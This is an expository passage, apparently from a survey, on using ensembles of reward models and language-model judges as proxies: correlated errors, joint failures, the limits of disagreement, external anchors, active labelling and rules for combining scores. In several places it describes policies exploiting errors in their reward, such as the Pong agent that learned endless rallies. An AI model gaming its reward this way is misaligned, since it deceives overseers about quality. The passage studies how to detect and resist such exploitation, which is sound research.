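Larger surveys find the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The average was 60% among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, against 33% at random, and 42% among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, against 13% at random. Part of this agreement comes from the questions rather than from anything the models share, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and the baselines don't account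 for that. Agreement was higher among models from the same company, models with the same architecture, and more accurate models. The link with accuracy remained after adjusting for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

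The similarity measure corrects for chance agreement, which is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, so independent models should score zero. The correction is necessary because two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. The cause is still unknown.

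Shared errors matter for optimisation because a judge can share them with the model it scores, as well as with other judges. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, since a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after a correction for accuracy. A judge from the same family as the policy may therefore be unable to detect some of the policy's errors from the start of training.

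The pattern persists in recent tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote doesn't show which one.

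### Pairs of errors and joint failures

The effective number of votes depends only on correlations between pairs of proxies. To fool a whole ensemble, an optimiser needs outputs on which all the proxies fail together, and pairwise correlations do not determine how common those are. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with three proxies. Each is wrong on half of all outputs, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, just as if their errors were independent. This can happen in at least two ways:

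| | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors come in pairs | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Errors come singly or all together | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The pairwise correlation is zero in both rows, so the formula gives an effective number of three for both. But the proxies all fail together on a quarter of outputs in one row and on none in the other. The error rate of a majority vote also differs greatly between the rows.

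Chen then measured joint failure directly, in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers, every model failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are not many, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A plausible explanation is that a few problems defeat everybody. If a share h of problems does so, and each of m models fails independently on the rest with probability a, then

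P(all fail) = h + (1 − h)aᵐ

Adding models reduces only the second term. With h = 5% and a = 30%, two models fail together on 13.6% of problems and ten on 5.0%, and adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%. A wrong answer key would also make all the models fail on the same problem, so Chen, in a similar programming test, kept only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. All 18 models in that test still failed on 5 of the 63 problems.

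Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failure, because with enough models one of them is likely to guess right. For each of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model chose the right option. When Chen removed the options and had the models write out their answers, all 18 failed on the same 10 questions. That count relies on a majority vote of five language models that graded the answers, and it ranges from 3 to 19 depending on how many graders must accept an answer. Chen tested how well models answer questions, which may not show how well they judge answers, since a model that cannot solve a problem may still recognise a bad solution to it.

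### Where shared errors come from

Most language-model judges and reward models start from networks pretrained on overlapping collections of public text, so they can all learn a false belief that is common in that text, whoever trained them. This would fit Kohli's finding that errors correlate almost as strongly between companies as within them, although neither Kohli nor Goel and colleagues traced errors to training data. Reward models that differ only in later training have even more in common. The section on experiments compares them with models that also differ in pretraining.

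Shared raters are another source of shared errors. If annotators tend to prefer confident prose, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will overrate it, and so will every other reward model trained on those choices. A mistake in the specification for the 27 programs could likewise have ended up in every version, so Knight and Leveson used one that had already been corrected in an earlier experiment. They also describe an experiment that used three specifications, written by the same author in different specification languages, and call its independence "syntactic only". Giving one judge several differently worded rubrics has the same weakness.

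Some outputs, such as a long proof with one subtle gap, are also hard for any proxy to judge. Kohli's simulation suggests that difficulty accounts for a small part of the shortfall on MNLI, 6.8% with three levels of difficulty and 13.5% with ten. But the simulation measures difficulty by how much people disagree, so an item that is easy for people but hard for language models counts as easy.

Finally, the target may include something that no proxy measures. Suppose a developer wants financial advice that leaves people better off ten years later, and scores it with a reward model, a language-model judge and a panel of readers. All three assess only the text, so even if they did so perfectly, they would all overrate advice that reads well but turns out badly. A later section gives a theorem about such omitted attributes.

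### Making proxies more independent

Verga and colleagues proposed panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) and, in Kohli's account, showed that panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets. Kohli points out that their comparison is with the average judge. Kohli's own panel also beat its average judge on MNLI, scoring 72.0% against 67.5%. But this is weak evidence that the judges' errors are independent, because averaging equally noisy scores reduces the error unless the errors are perfectly correlated. Even a panel whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 would beat its average judge. A panel is a sensible choice for a developer who does not know which judge is best, but testing the judges on a labelled sample may reveal one that does better than the panel.

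Variety helps most among proxies of similar quality. Chen tested every possible trio from 15 models. On a harder test, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because weaker models outvoted it. When Chen combined three different models of similar accuracy, the combination beat three samples from the best model by about 2.7 points. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated samples. With another way of combining the answers, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

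A developer who wants proxies with less correlated errors must first measure those errors against evidence from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this evidence distorts the result, because it enters every proxy's measured error and looks like shared error. Suppose four proxies have independent errors with variance 1, and the developer compares them with a human rating whose noise also has variance 1. The measured errors will have a correlation of 0.5, and the four proxies will seem equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the errors against two separate references and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels the noise. This works only if the references' errors are independent of each other and of the proxies' errors. An exact verifier and a separate judge are therefore a better pair than two related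 language models.

The same reasoning supports combining an exact check, a human rating and a learned score. For a program, these might be a set of tests, an expert's review and a reward model's score. A persuasive explanation may raise the expert's rating and the reward model's score, but it doesn't affect whether the tests pass. The tests may miss a case that the expert notices. If the errors of these three proxies had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to 2.5 independent proxies, which is more than any number of proxies with a correlation of 0.5 could provide. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, since Kohli, Chen, Goel and Kim all compared language models with one another.

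People who mix methods still need to look for common causes of failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, and they note that hardware designers search for such causes and change their designs to address them. In the programming example, the reward model should not have learned from the same expert's ratings, or it will share that expert's tastes. The tests and the code should also have different authors. A programmer who forgets that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees will probably forget to test for it, and a language model that writes both may do the same.

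## What disagreement between proxies reveals

A developer can compare the scores of several proxies without knowing the right answer, so disagreement is evidence that is easy to collect. If two proxies measure the same quality on the same scale but give one output different scores, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the difference. For example, if the scores are 4 points apart, at least one is off by 2 points or more.

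A similar rule holds for larger ensembles. Let disagreement be the average squared distance of the proxies' scores from their mean. Then, for any output,

average squared error of the proxies = disagreement + (error of the mean)²

Disagreement therefore sets a minimum on how wrong the proxies are individually. It does not limit the last term, which matters most for a system that selects outputs by their average score.

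### When the premises fail

Proxies are sometimes meant to disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes ensembles of eight reward models whose votes should split in the same proportions as the annotators' votes, so a split among the models is not an error. A later section covers how to recognise disagreements that reflect people's values.

Scores from different reward models are hard to put on the same scale because comparisons do not fix a model's zero point. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the zero point can differ from one prompt to the next. Suppose two reward models give identical scores, except that one adds 3 points to every answer to a programming question. They always pick the same winner, but their disagreement on each of those answers is 2.25. Afrin and Shihab include a separate term for such offsets in their formula for expected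 disagreement, and they point out that calibrating scores over a whole dataset does not remove it. A developer can remove the offset by subtracting each proxy's average score over the candidates for a prompt, or by comparing the proxies' predictions about which of two answers is better. Neither method corrects a proxy that makes the differences between answers too large.

Even when both premises hold, agreement between proxies does not show that they are right. If all the proxies give the same score, disagreement is zero, and the equation above implies only that each proxy is exactly as wrong as their mean, which can be wrong by any amount. In Kohli's test of nine judges, for instance, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts on one dataset were wrong.

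### Shared and proxy-specific error

Afrin and Shihab's analysis explains which errors disagreement can detect. In its simplest form, each proxy's error is c + u, where c is the same for every proxy and u is specific to one. Both average zero, and they are independent of each other and between proxies. Averaging J proxies leaves c as it was and divides the variance of u by J:

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

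To find the disagreement, subtract the mean score from each proxy's score. The output's quality and c are common to all the scores, so both cancel, and only differences between the u terms remain:

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

This formula does not include shared error, so disagreement can be high or low whatever the shared error. The invented scores below illustrate the four combinations of high or low disagreement with high or low shared error, for four reward models that all learned from annotators who seldom checked references.

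| Output | Four scores | Disagreement | True quality | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in a familiar format | 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 | 0.01 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct answer in an unusual format | 4, 0, 3, 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer in a familiar format that cites an invented study | 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 | 0.01 | −1 | 3 |
| Answer in an unusual format that cites an invented study | 4, 0, 3, 1 | 2.5 | −1 | 3 |

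Discarding the outputs with high disagreement would remove one good answer and one bad one. The familiar-looking answer with the invented study would remain, with the same scores as the correct answer in the first row.

Disagreement is also a poor way to choose between ensembles, because the ensemble whose proxies agree more can be the worse one. In the earlier example with 32 candidates, raising the correlation between four proxies' errors from 0 to 0.5 halves their expected disagreement, from 0.75 to 0.375, but roughly doubles the overstatement of the winner's value, from 0.46 to 1.01.

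Disagreement does help a developer estimate how much they could gain from more proxies of the same kind. Dividing expected disagreement by J − 1 gives Var(u)/J, the part of the mean's error variance that further averaging could remove. For the four correlated proxies, that is 0.375/3 = 0.125 out of a total error variance of 0.625. The remaining 0.5 is shared error, which a developer cannot determine from the scores.

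In the 32-candidate example, disagreement between the proxies can't serve as a warning about particular outputs, because a candidate on which they disagree sharply is no more likely to be overrated than any other. This follows from a standard result in statistics that the spread of a set of scores is independent of their mean when errors are normal and equally variable for every output.

Disagreement becomes a useful warning if some outputs are harder to score than others. Suppose that u has a variance of 9 for unfamiliar outputs and 1 for the rest. With four proxies, expected disagreement is 6.75 for the unfamiliar outputs and 0.75 for the others, and u contributes 2.25 to the variance of the mean error instead of 0.25. A search for high scores will favour unfamiliar outputs whose errors happen to raise their mean score, and the wide spread of their scores will tend to reveal them. The spread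 may also reveal some shared error if c also grows on unfamiliar outputs. This is plausible where reward models extrapolate beyond their training data in different directions. It is much less plausible for a bias that they all learned from the same annotators, because that training would lead them to agree.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

A more sophisticated statistic computed from the proxies' scores would not reveal an error that all the proxies share. Suppose half of a language model's answers sound confident and half sound hesitant, and every proxy scores the confident ones 2 points higher on average. The confident answers may really be 2 points better, or the two kinds may be equally good, with every proxy overrating confident answers by 1 point and underrating hesitant ones by 1 point. Both explanations predict the same scores from every proxy. Selecting for a high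 average score produces more confident answers in either case, but it improves quality only if they really are better.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example:

1. Each proxy's score for an output is its quality plus that proxy's error.
2. Choose any quantity h that varies between outputs and averages zero.
3. Add h to the quality of each output and subtract it from every proxy's error.
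4. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, and the errors still average zero.
5. The error of the mean has changed by −h, although nothing in the scores has changed.

Any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result before and after the change, so it cannot determine the shared error. Adding proxies or scoring more outputs does not help, because h cancels in every score. For example, if h were the average quality minus each output's quality, all outputs would be equally good after the change, and everything the proxies agreed on would be shared error.

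Assumptions about how the scores arise can rule out some explanations of them, but weak assumptions can leave several. If a developer assumes only that quality and error are independent, the covariance between two proxies' scores is Var(quality) + Var(c), which is 1.5 for the correlated proxies in the 32-candidate example. A quality variance of 1 and a shared error variance of 0.5 would explain this figure, but so would a quality variance of 1.5 and no shared error. Afrin and Shihab discuss a method called CARE, which can separate quality from shared influences on the judges without labelled examples if its stronger assumptions hold, but it is difficult to know whether they do.

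### What an external anchor adds

An external anchor is evidence about quality that does not come from the ensemble, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer. It rules out explanations that the scores alone leave open. If an exact check establishes the quality of an output, adding h to that quality would contradict the check. But the check provides little evidence about outputs of a different kind, where the proxies may share some other error, so the developer needs anchors for the outputs that optimisation produces.

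Most anchors are noisy, and the noise of a single anchor looks like shared error. This noise adds its full variance to the measured variance of the mean error, but it cancels when the proxies are compared with each other, so their disagreement doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab simulated four proxies whose mean error had a true variance of 0.625. An anchor with a noise variance of 1 produced an estimate of 1.626.

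When they instead took the covariance between the errors measured against two independent anchors, the estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level.

If the two anchors share some noise, the estimate is too high, which at least errs on the side of caution. If an anchor shares the proxies' own error, the estimate can be too low. Suppose the first anchor is a rating by the annotators who supplied the reward models' training data, and its error is exactly c. Subtracting this anchor removes the shared error from the first measurement, so the covariance contains only Var(u)/J, even if the second anchor is perfect. In that case, the developer would have been better off using the second anchor alone.

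Afrin and Shihab had trouble finding two suitable anchors on real tasks. They used two reward models from outside the ensemble, one from the Llama family and one from the Mistral family, to score eight answers per prompt from a small Qwen model. On school mathematics problems, the anchors' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. Where at least one of the eight answers was correct, the two anchors ranked a correct one first on 73% and 66% of problems. On open-ended prompts, their correlation was −0.21. Two measures of the same quality with independent noise should correlate positively, so at least one assumption seems to fail there. The anchors also gave different estimates of how much quality was lost on open-ended prompts by choosing the ensemble's top-ranked answer instead of the best candidate. The average loss was 4.0 by one anchor and 7.3 by the other.

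Exact checks also have limits. In a programming test, none of the small model's programs passed, so the check could not distinguish between them. The mathematics problems had a usable exact check, which Afrin and Shihab combined with a reward model to estimate the error variance for the guarantee described earlier. The guarantee proved uninformative because the sample was so small that the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with a median estimate of only 0.017.

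### Choosing what to label by disagreement

If anchors are expensive, it seems sensible to collect them for the outputs that the proxies disagree about. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed this idea before reward models existed. In its method, a committee of learners trains on the same examples, and a teacher then labels an input that half of them classify one way and half the other.

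Their simplest illustration is a guessing game. The teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner may ask whether it is higher or lower than any chosen value. Each guess from a committee of learners must fit the answers so far, so the guesses spread over the interval that could still contain the number. A value that splits a large committee evenly lies near the middle of this interval, so asking about it roughly halves the interval. Twenty such questions reduce the interval to about a millionth of its original length, whereas twenty random questions reduce it only to about an eleventh on average. Seung and colleagues found a similar advantage for perceptrons, very simple neural networks. The error eventually fell exponentially with disagreement-based questions, but only as an inverse power of the number of examples with random ones.

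The theory assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake and that some setting of the learners' parameters reproduces the teacher's rule exactly. Under these assumptions, the correct answer is always among those the committee could give. This isn't guaranteed for reward models. If none of them can represent what people want, they may agree on a wrong answer, and the method will then never select that case as a query.

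Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained three reward models on different resamples of the same human comparisons. Each time they needed labels, they drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as they planned to show people and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They reported that in some tasks this method led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. By a later count, it helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

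They also compared collecting labels throughout training with collecting them all at the start, which bears on where anchors are needed. When they collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of what mattered, because the labels could not cover behaviour that had not yet appeared. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

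*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a clearer benefit on a simulated running task. When the ensemble started with 50 labelled comparisons, choosing further comparisons by ensemble disagreement gave a score of 41.6, against 34.2 for random choice. The advantage was smaller when the ensemble started with 25, probably because it was too poor to estimate disagreement well. It was also smaller with 100, which may have been enough to learn the task anyway.

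The approach worked less well for language. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. All the members started from the same pretrained network, but each had a different random final layer and trained on a different random half of the data. From every 16 comparisons, the method chose one to label, up to a total of 4,096. Choosing by the variance of the members' predictions was no better than choosing at random. Two alternatives also did no better than random, including one that picked the comparisons whose predicted outcome was closest to even. They suspect that this alternative wasted labels on pairs that people could barely choose between, where one more person's choice is close to random.

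Variance between members was supposed to avoid that problem by isolating what the ensemble had not yet learned. To test this, Gleave and Irving treated a reward model trained on the full dataset as the truth, then trained ensembles on part of the data, labeled by that model. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in error. They attributed the weak correlation to the members' common pretrained network, which made the members too similar. Much of the error was therefore shared, and disagreement could not detect it. Even 0.36 may be too high, because any mistake the ensemble shared with the model treated as the truth did not count as an error.

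### Recent tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether choosing labels this way is worth the effort, partly because researchers have tested different selection rules. Active selection clearly helped in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which studied reward models that grade the individual steps of a solution. Training on 256,000 actively selected examples gave consistently better results than training on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million.

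Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several rules for choosing which two answers to a prompt to label. They generated candidate answers with 30 language models and estimated uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble's predictions. One rule picked the pair about which the ensemble was most uncertain. The best results came from two new rules that also used the uncertainty estimates but looked for pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. With these rules, the method matched or beat earlier ways of building datasets using as little as a sixth of the labels. Uncertainty was useful here, but not as the only criterion. The ensemble consisted of small networks on top of one frozen language model, so they all lack any information that this model leaves out. The labels came from another language model rather than people.

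Other tests found little or no gain. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Their rule first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large difference in implied reward. It did not use ensemble disagreement. Compared with choosing pairs at random, the rule did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did seem to prevent some failures. With one small model, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points on average, though this varied widely between runs, while the uncertainty-based rule left accuracy almost unchanged. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may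 not apply to much larger ones.

Smaller comparisons suggest the same. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs in a simulated control task, but finds that the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), actively trained reward models tended to choose better answers from sets of eight, though some confidence intervals included zero. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested choosing questions by disagreement on 12 control tasks with simulated labels. Its proposed method did badly on two tasks and looked worse overall than the same method with random questions. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, disagreement did not beat random choice for any of the methods tested. Real annotators differ and make mistakes, so a disputed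 comparison may have no clear answer to learn.

In a pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a language model on either high-disagreement prompts or random ones. Over three training runs, disagreement-based selection raised an outside judge's score by an average of 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This interval is too wide to tell whether the selection helped. The pilot was also limited because the labels in both cases came from the ensemble's own average score, which provides no new evidence about errors its members share, however well the prompts are chosen.

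Labels from outside the ensemble could correct errors the proxies share, but using disagreement to choose what to label will miss outputs on which the proxies are confidently wrong together. Checking a random sample of the outputs the proxies agree on can find these cases, and the sample can be small if they are common. At the 9.1% error rate among unanimous verdicts in Kohli's test, 32 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. If only one agreed output in a thousand were wrong, reaching the same chance would take about 3,000 checks.

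## Rules for combining scores that conflict

When proxies disagree about an output, a developer who wants one number has to choose an aggregation rule, which is a formula for combining their scores. The choice affects which errors an optimiser can exploit. No rule works properly until the scores are on a common scale.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

A reward model's scores can shift by a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. When scores are combined by averaging, the shift doesn't change which answer wins, because it adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt, but it can change the winner under other rules.

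Suppose one reward model gives answers A and B scores of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 2. A has the higher mean (2 against 1) and the higher minimum (1 against 0). Adding 5 to both of the first model's scores leaves A one point ahead on the mean but gives B the higher minimum, 2 against 1. The second model's scores are now always lower, so the minimum is always that model's score. Similarly, the median of three models can become the score of whichever model has the middle constant added to its scores. A penalty on disagreement is also sensitive to such shifts, since subtracting half the variance from the mean favours A before the shift and B after it.

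Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, remove this freedom during training. For each pair of answers they penalise

η × [score(preferred answer) + score(rejected answer)]²

where η is a small positive number. If a pair has scores of 7 and 5, shifting them to 1 and −1 removes the penalty and keeps the lead of 2, so the fit to the annotators' choice is as good as before. (The printed formula adds this term to a quantity that training maximises, which would push the scores away from zero, so the sign must be a slip.) Reward models that learn from labels on single outputs, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free constant and need no such correction.

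With this penalty, a score of zero means roughly midway between the two answers in a training pair. For a new prompt, the network has to extrapolate that midpoint. Other methods subtract a baseline for each prompt after training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts each ensemble member's average score on answers to the same prompt that the member did not train on, then takes the minimum over the ensemble. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract the score of a reference answer. For helpfulness, they sample 64 answers to each prompt to estimate the score that 85% of answers fall below. Zero then means that an answer is as good as a rather good one from the original model, which is easier to interpret than a midpoint.

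These methods align the zero points but do not guarantee that a one-point lead reflects the same difference in quality on every proxy. Calibration can address this by fitting a function from each proxy's scores to quality, using outputs of known quality that were held out of training. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases, to match each judge's scores to human annotations. Afrin and Shihab point out that replacing scores with ranks is not enough, because the gap between first and second place may be large for one proxy and tiny for another.

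With enough labels, even a badly biased proxy can be useful. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined judges' votes on which of two answers was better, then calibrated the resulting probabilities on half of the labelled pairs and tested them on the other half. On one benchmark with 174 reward models, using all of them gave a log loss (a measure of error in probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. In Li's theoretical model, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because its vote can be reversed. This works for fixed pairs of answers, but if a developer reversed the vote in a training reward, the policy would earn points for anything that judge scored low, including answers that deserved a low score.

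### Means, weighted means and medians

The *mean* suits proxies that are about equally accurate and have independent errors. Averaging J proxies reduces an error in one of them to 1/J of its size but never removes it. A policy can therefore still exploit one faulty reward model when all the others are accurate, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) notes.

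A *covariance-weighted mean* gives less weight to proxies that are noisy or that repeat one another's errors. If Σ is the table of the errors' variances and covariances, and **1** is a column of ones, the weights with the smallest error variance are

weights = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

When the proxies' errors are independent, each proxy's weight is proportional to one over its error variance. The earlier pair of proxies, with error standard deviations of 1 and 2, get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Their combined error has a standard deviation of 0.89, compared with 1 for the more accurate proxy alone and 1.12 for the plain mean. When equally noisy proxies have highly correlated errors, they split roughly the weight that one of them would get alone. For example, if two of three equally noisy proxies have errors with a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, the third gets 49% of the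 weight and the other two get 26% each.

The formula can also produce negative weights. If the errors of the first pair had a correlation of 0.8, the weights would be 1.33 and −0.33. A negative weight is sensible on ordinary outputs, because the noisier proxy's score helps estimate the other proxy's error, but it is dangerous under optimisation, because the policy gains by lowering the noisier proxy's score. Developers can require the weights to be at least zero, as Afrin and Shihab did in their experiments.

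A noisy external anchor does less damage here than it does to estimates of shared error. Because the weights add up to one, noise that is independent of the proxies' errors adds the same amount to the measured variance of every weighted mean, so the best weights stay the same. Sample size is a bigger problem, because ten proxies have 10 variances and 45 covariances to estimate, and mistakes in these can produce poor weights. Economic forecasters have had the same problem since Bates and Granger proposed such weights in 1969. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the "forecast combination puzzle", the finding that plain averages often beat weights that should in theory be better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work showing that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. In a small test with five judges,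 Afrin and Shihab likewise found no rule that selected reliably better answers than the plain mean.

The *median* is the middle score, or the average of the middle two if the number of proxies is even. It guards against rare, huge errors but also ignores a minority that is right, so an optimiser needs to exploit only a little over half of the proxies. Forecasting researchers have not settled whether the mean or the median is generally more accurate. A trimmed mean, which drops a few of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, is a compromise between the mean and the median.

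### Cautious rules

A pessimistic rule lowers an output's score when the proxies disagree. The simplest is to take the *minimum* score, which Coste and colleagues call worst-case optimisation. The minimum does not overrate an output as long as at least one proxy doesn't, and that proxy can differ between outputs. This protects well against rare, huge errors, because the minimum is far too high only when all J proxies make a large error. If their errors are independent and follow a power law with exponent a, the probability of an error above x falls as x^(−Ja), instead of x^(−a) as with the mean. The weakness of the minimum is that one proxy can give an output a low score regardless of the others. If one reward model wrongly penalises an unusual format, a policy trained on the minimum will learn to avoid that format.

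A milder rule, which Coste and colleagues call uncertainty-weighted optimisation, is the *mean minus a multiple of the variance*:

combined score = mean − c × variance

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and the variance is the measure of disagreement from the previous section. A proxy that badly overrates an output raises the variance much more than the mean, so the penalty cancels the gain. The rule works if wide disagreement is a sign of overrating. It misses errors that most proxies share, since these cause little disagreement. The right value of c depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the standard deviation instead.

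Cautious rules do worse than the mean when errors are ordinary noise. In the earlier example with 32 candidates and four independent proxies, selecting by the mean gives an average quality of 1.85. Subtracting half the variance lowers this to about 1.8, because disagreement in that example is unrelated to overrating and the penalty only adds randomness to the choice. Using the minimum lowers it to about 1.7, because the lowest of four noisy scores varies more than their average. Cautious rules improve on the mean only when some outputs have much larger errors than others and the proxies do not all share those errors.

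### One formula behind the rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that connects the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. The formula starts from a probability distribution p over the score r that an output deserves. For an ensemble of J proxies, p can give each proxy's score a probability of 1/J.

Now imagine an adversary who wants the output to look as bad as possible. The adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, but has to pay b times the KL divergence between them. The combined score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

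combined score = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q, p) }

where E_Q[r] is the average score under Q. The solution takes a few lines:

1. Let C = E_p[exp(−r/b)]. Multiply each probability in p by exp(−r/b) and divide by C, so that the probabilities again sum to one. Call the result Q*. It moves probability from high scores to low ones.
2. By this definition, log p(r) = log Q*(r) + r/b + log C.
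3. KL(Q, p) is the average under Q of log Q(r) − log p(r), so it equals KL(Q, Q*) − E_Q[r]/b − log C.
4. Multiplying by b and adding E_Q[r] makes the two terms in E_Q[r] cancel. The adversary's total is b × KL(Q, Q*) − b log C.
5. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, which gives

combined score = −b log E_p[exp(−r/b)]

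When b is large, distortion is heavily penalized, so the adversary hardly changes p. Then exp(−r/b) is close to 1 − r/b, its average is close to 1 − mean/b, and the logarithm of that average is close to −mean/b. Multiplying by −b gives the mean.

When b is small, distortion is cheap, and the adversary puts nearly all the probability on the lowest score. If m of the J proxies give that score, the others contribute almost nothing to the average, and the formula comes to approximately

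minimum + b log(J/m)

The second term disappears as b approaches zero, which leaves the minimum.

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/b)] = exp(−μ/b + σ²/(2b²)). The combined score is then exactly μ − σ²/(2b), which is the variance rule with c = 1/(2b).

Uncertainty about the reward can also lead to an optimistic rule. Hahami and colleagues derive one, b log E_p[exp(r/b)], by treating the choice of outputs as Bayesian inference with an uncertain reward. Under this formula, disagreement raises an output's score. They choose the pessimistic version, in which an adversary represents the optimiser, because they expect training to produce a policy that exploits errors in its reward.

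### Ten proxies and a disputed output

In an invented example, eight of ten proxies give an output a score of 2 and the other two give it −2, while all ten give a rival output 1. Hahami and colleagues illustrate their formula with an ensemble that splits in the same way. Every rule gives the rival a combined score of 1, so the disputed output wins under any rule that scores it above 1. The disputed output's scores have a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 2.56.

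| Rule | Score of the disputed output | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | Disputed output |
| Median | 2 | Disputed output |
| Minimum | −2 | Rival |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.4 | Rival |
| Mean minus half the variance (b = 1) | −0.08 | Rival |
| Formula, b = 1 | −0.46 | Rival |
| Mean minus twice the variance (b = 0.25) | −3.92 | Rival |
| Formula, b = 0.25 | −1.60 | Rival |

For b = 1, the formula gives the disputed output a score of −log(0.8e⁻² + 0.2e²) = −log(1.586) = −0.46. The adversary raises the probability of the two low scores from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average score to −1.73, and the penalty for this distortion adds back 1.27. With a milder adversary, at b = 10, the disputed output scores 1.06 and stays in front. The winner changes when b is about 7.

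A covariance-weighted mean could favour either output, depending on how the proxies' past errors were correlated. Suppose all ten proxies are equally noisy. If the eight that gave a 2 always make the same errors, and the two that gave a −2 err independently, the eight count as one vote and the combined score is (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.67. If instead the two always make the same errors and the eight err independently, the score is (16 − 2)/9 = 1.56. The other rules cannot distinguish these cases. The formula can do so only if p reflects the difference, which it does not when every proxy has a probability of 1/J.

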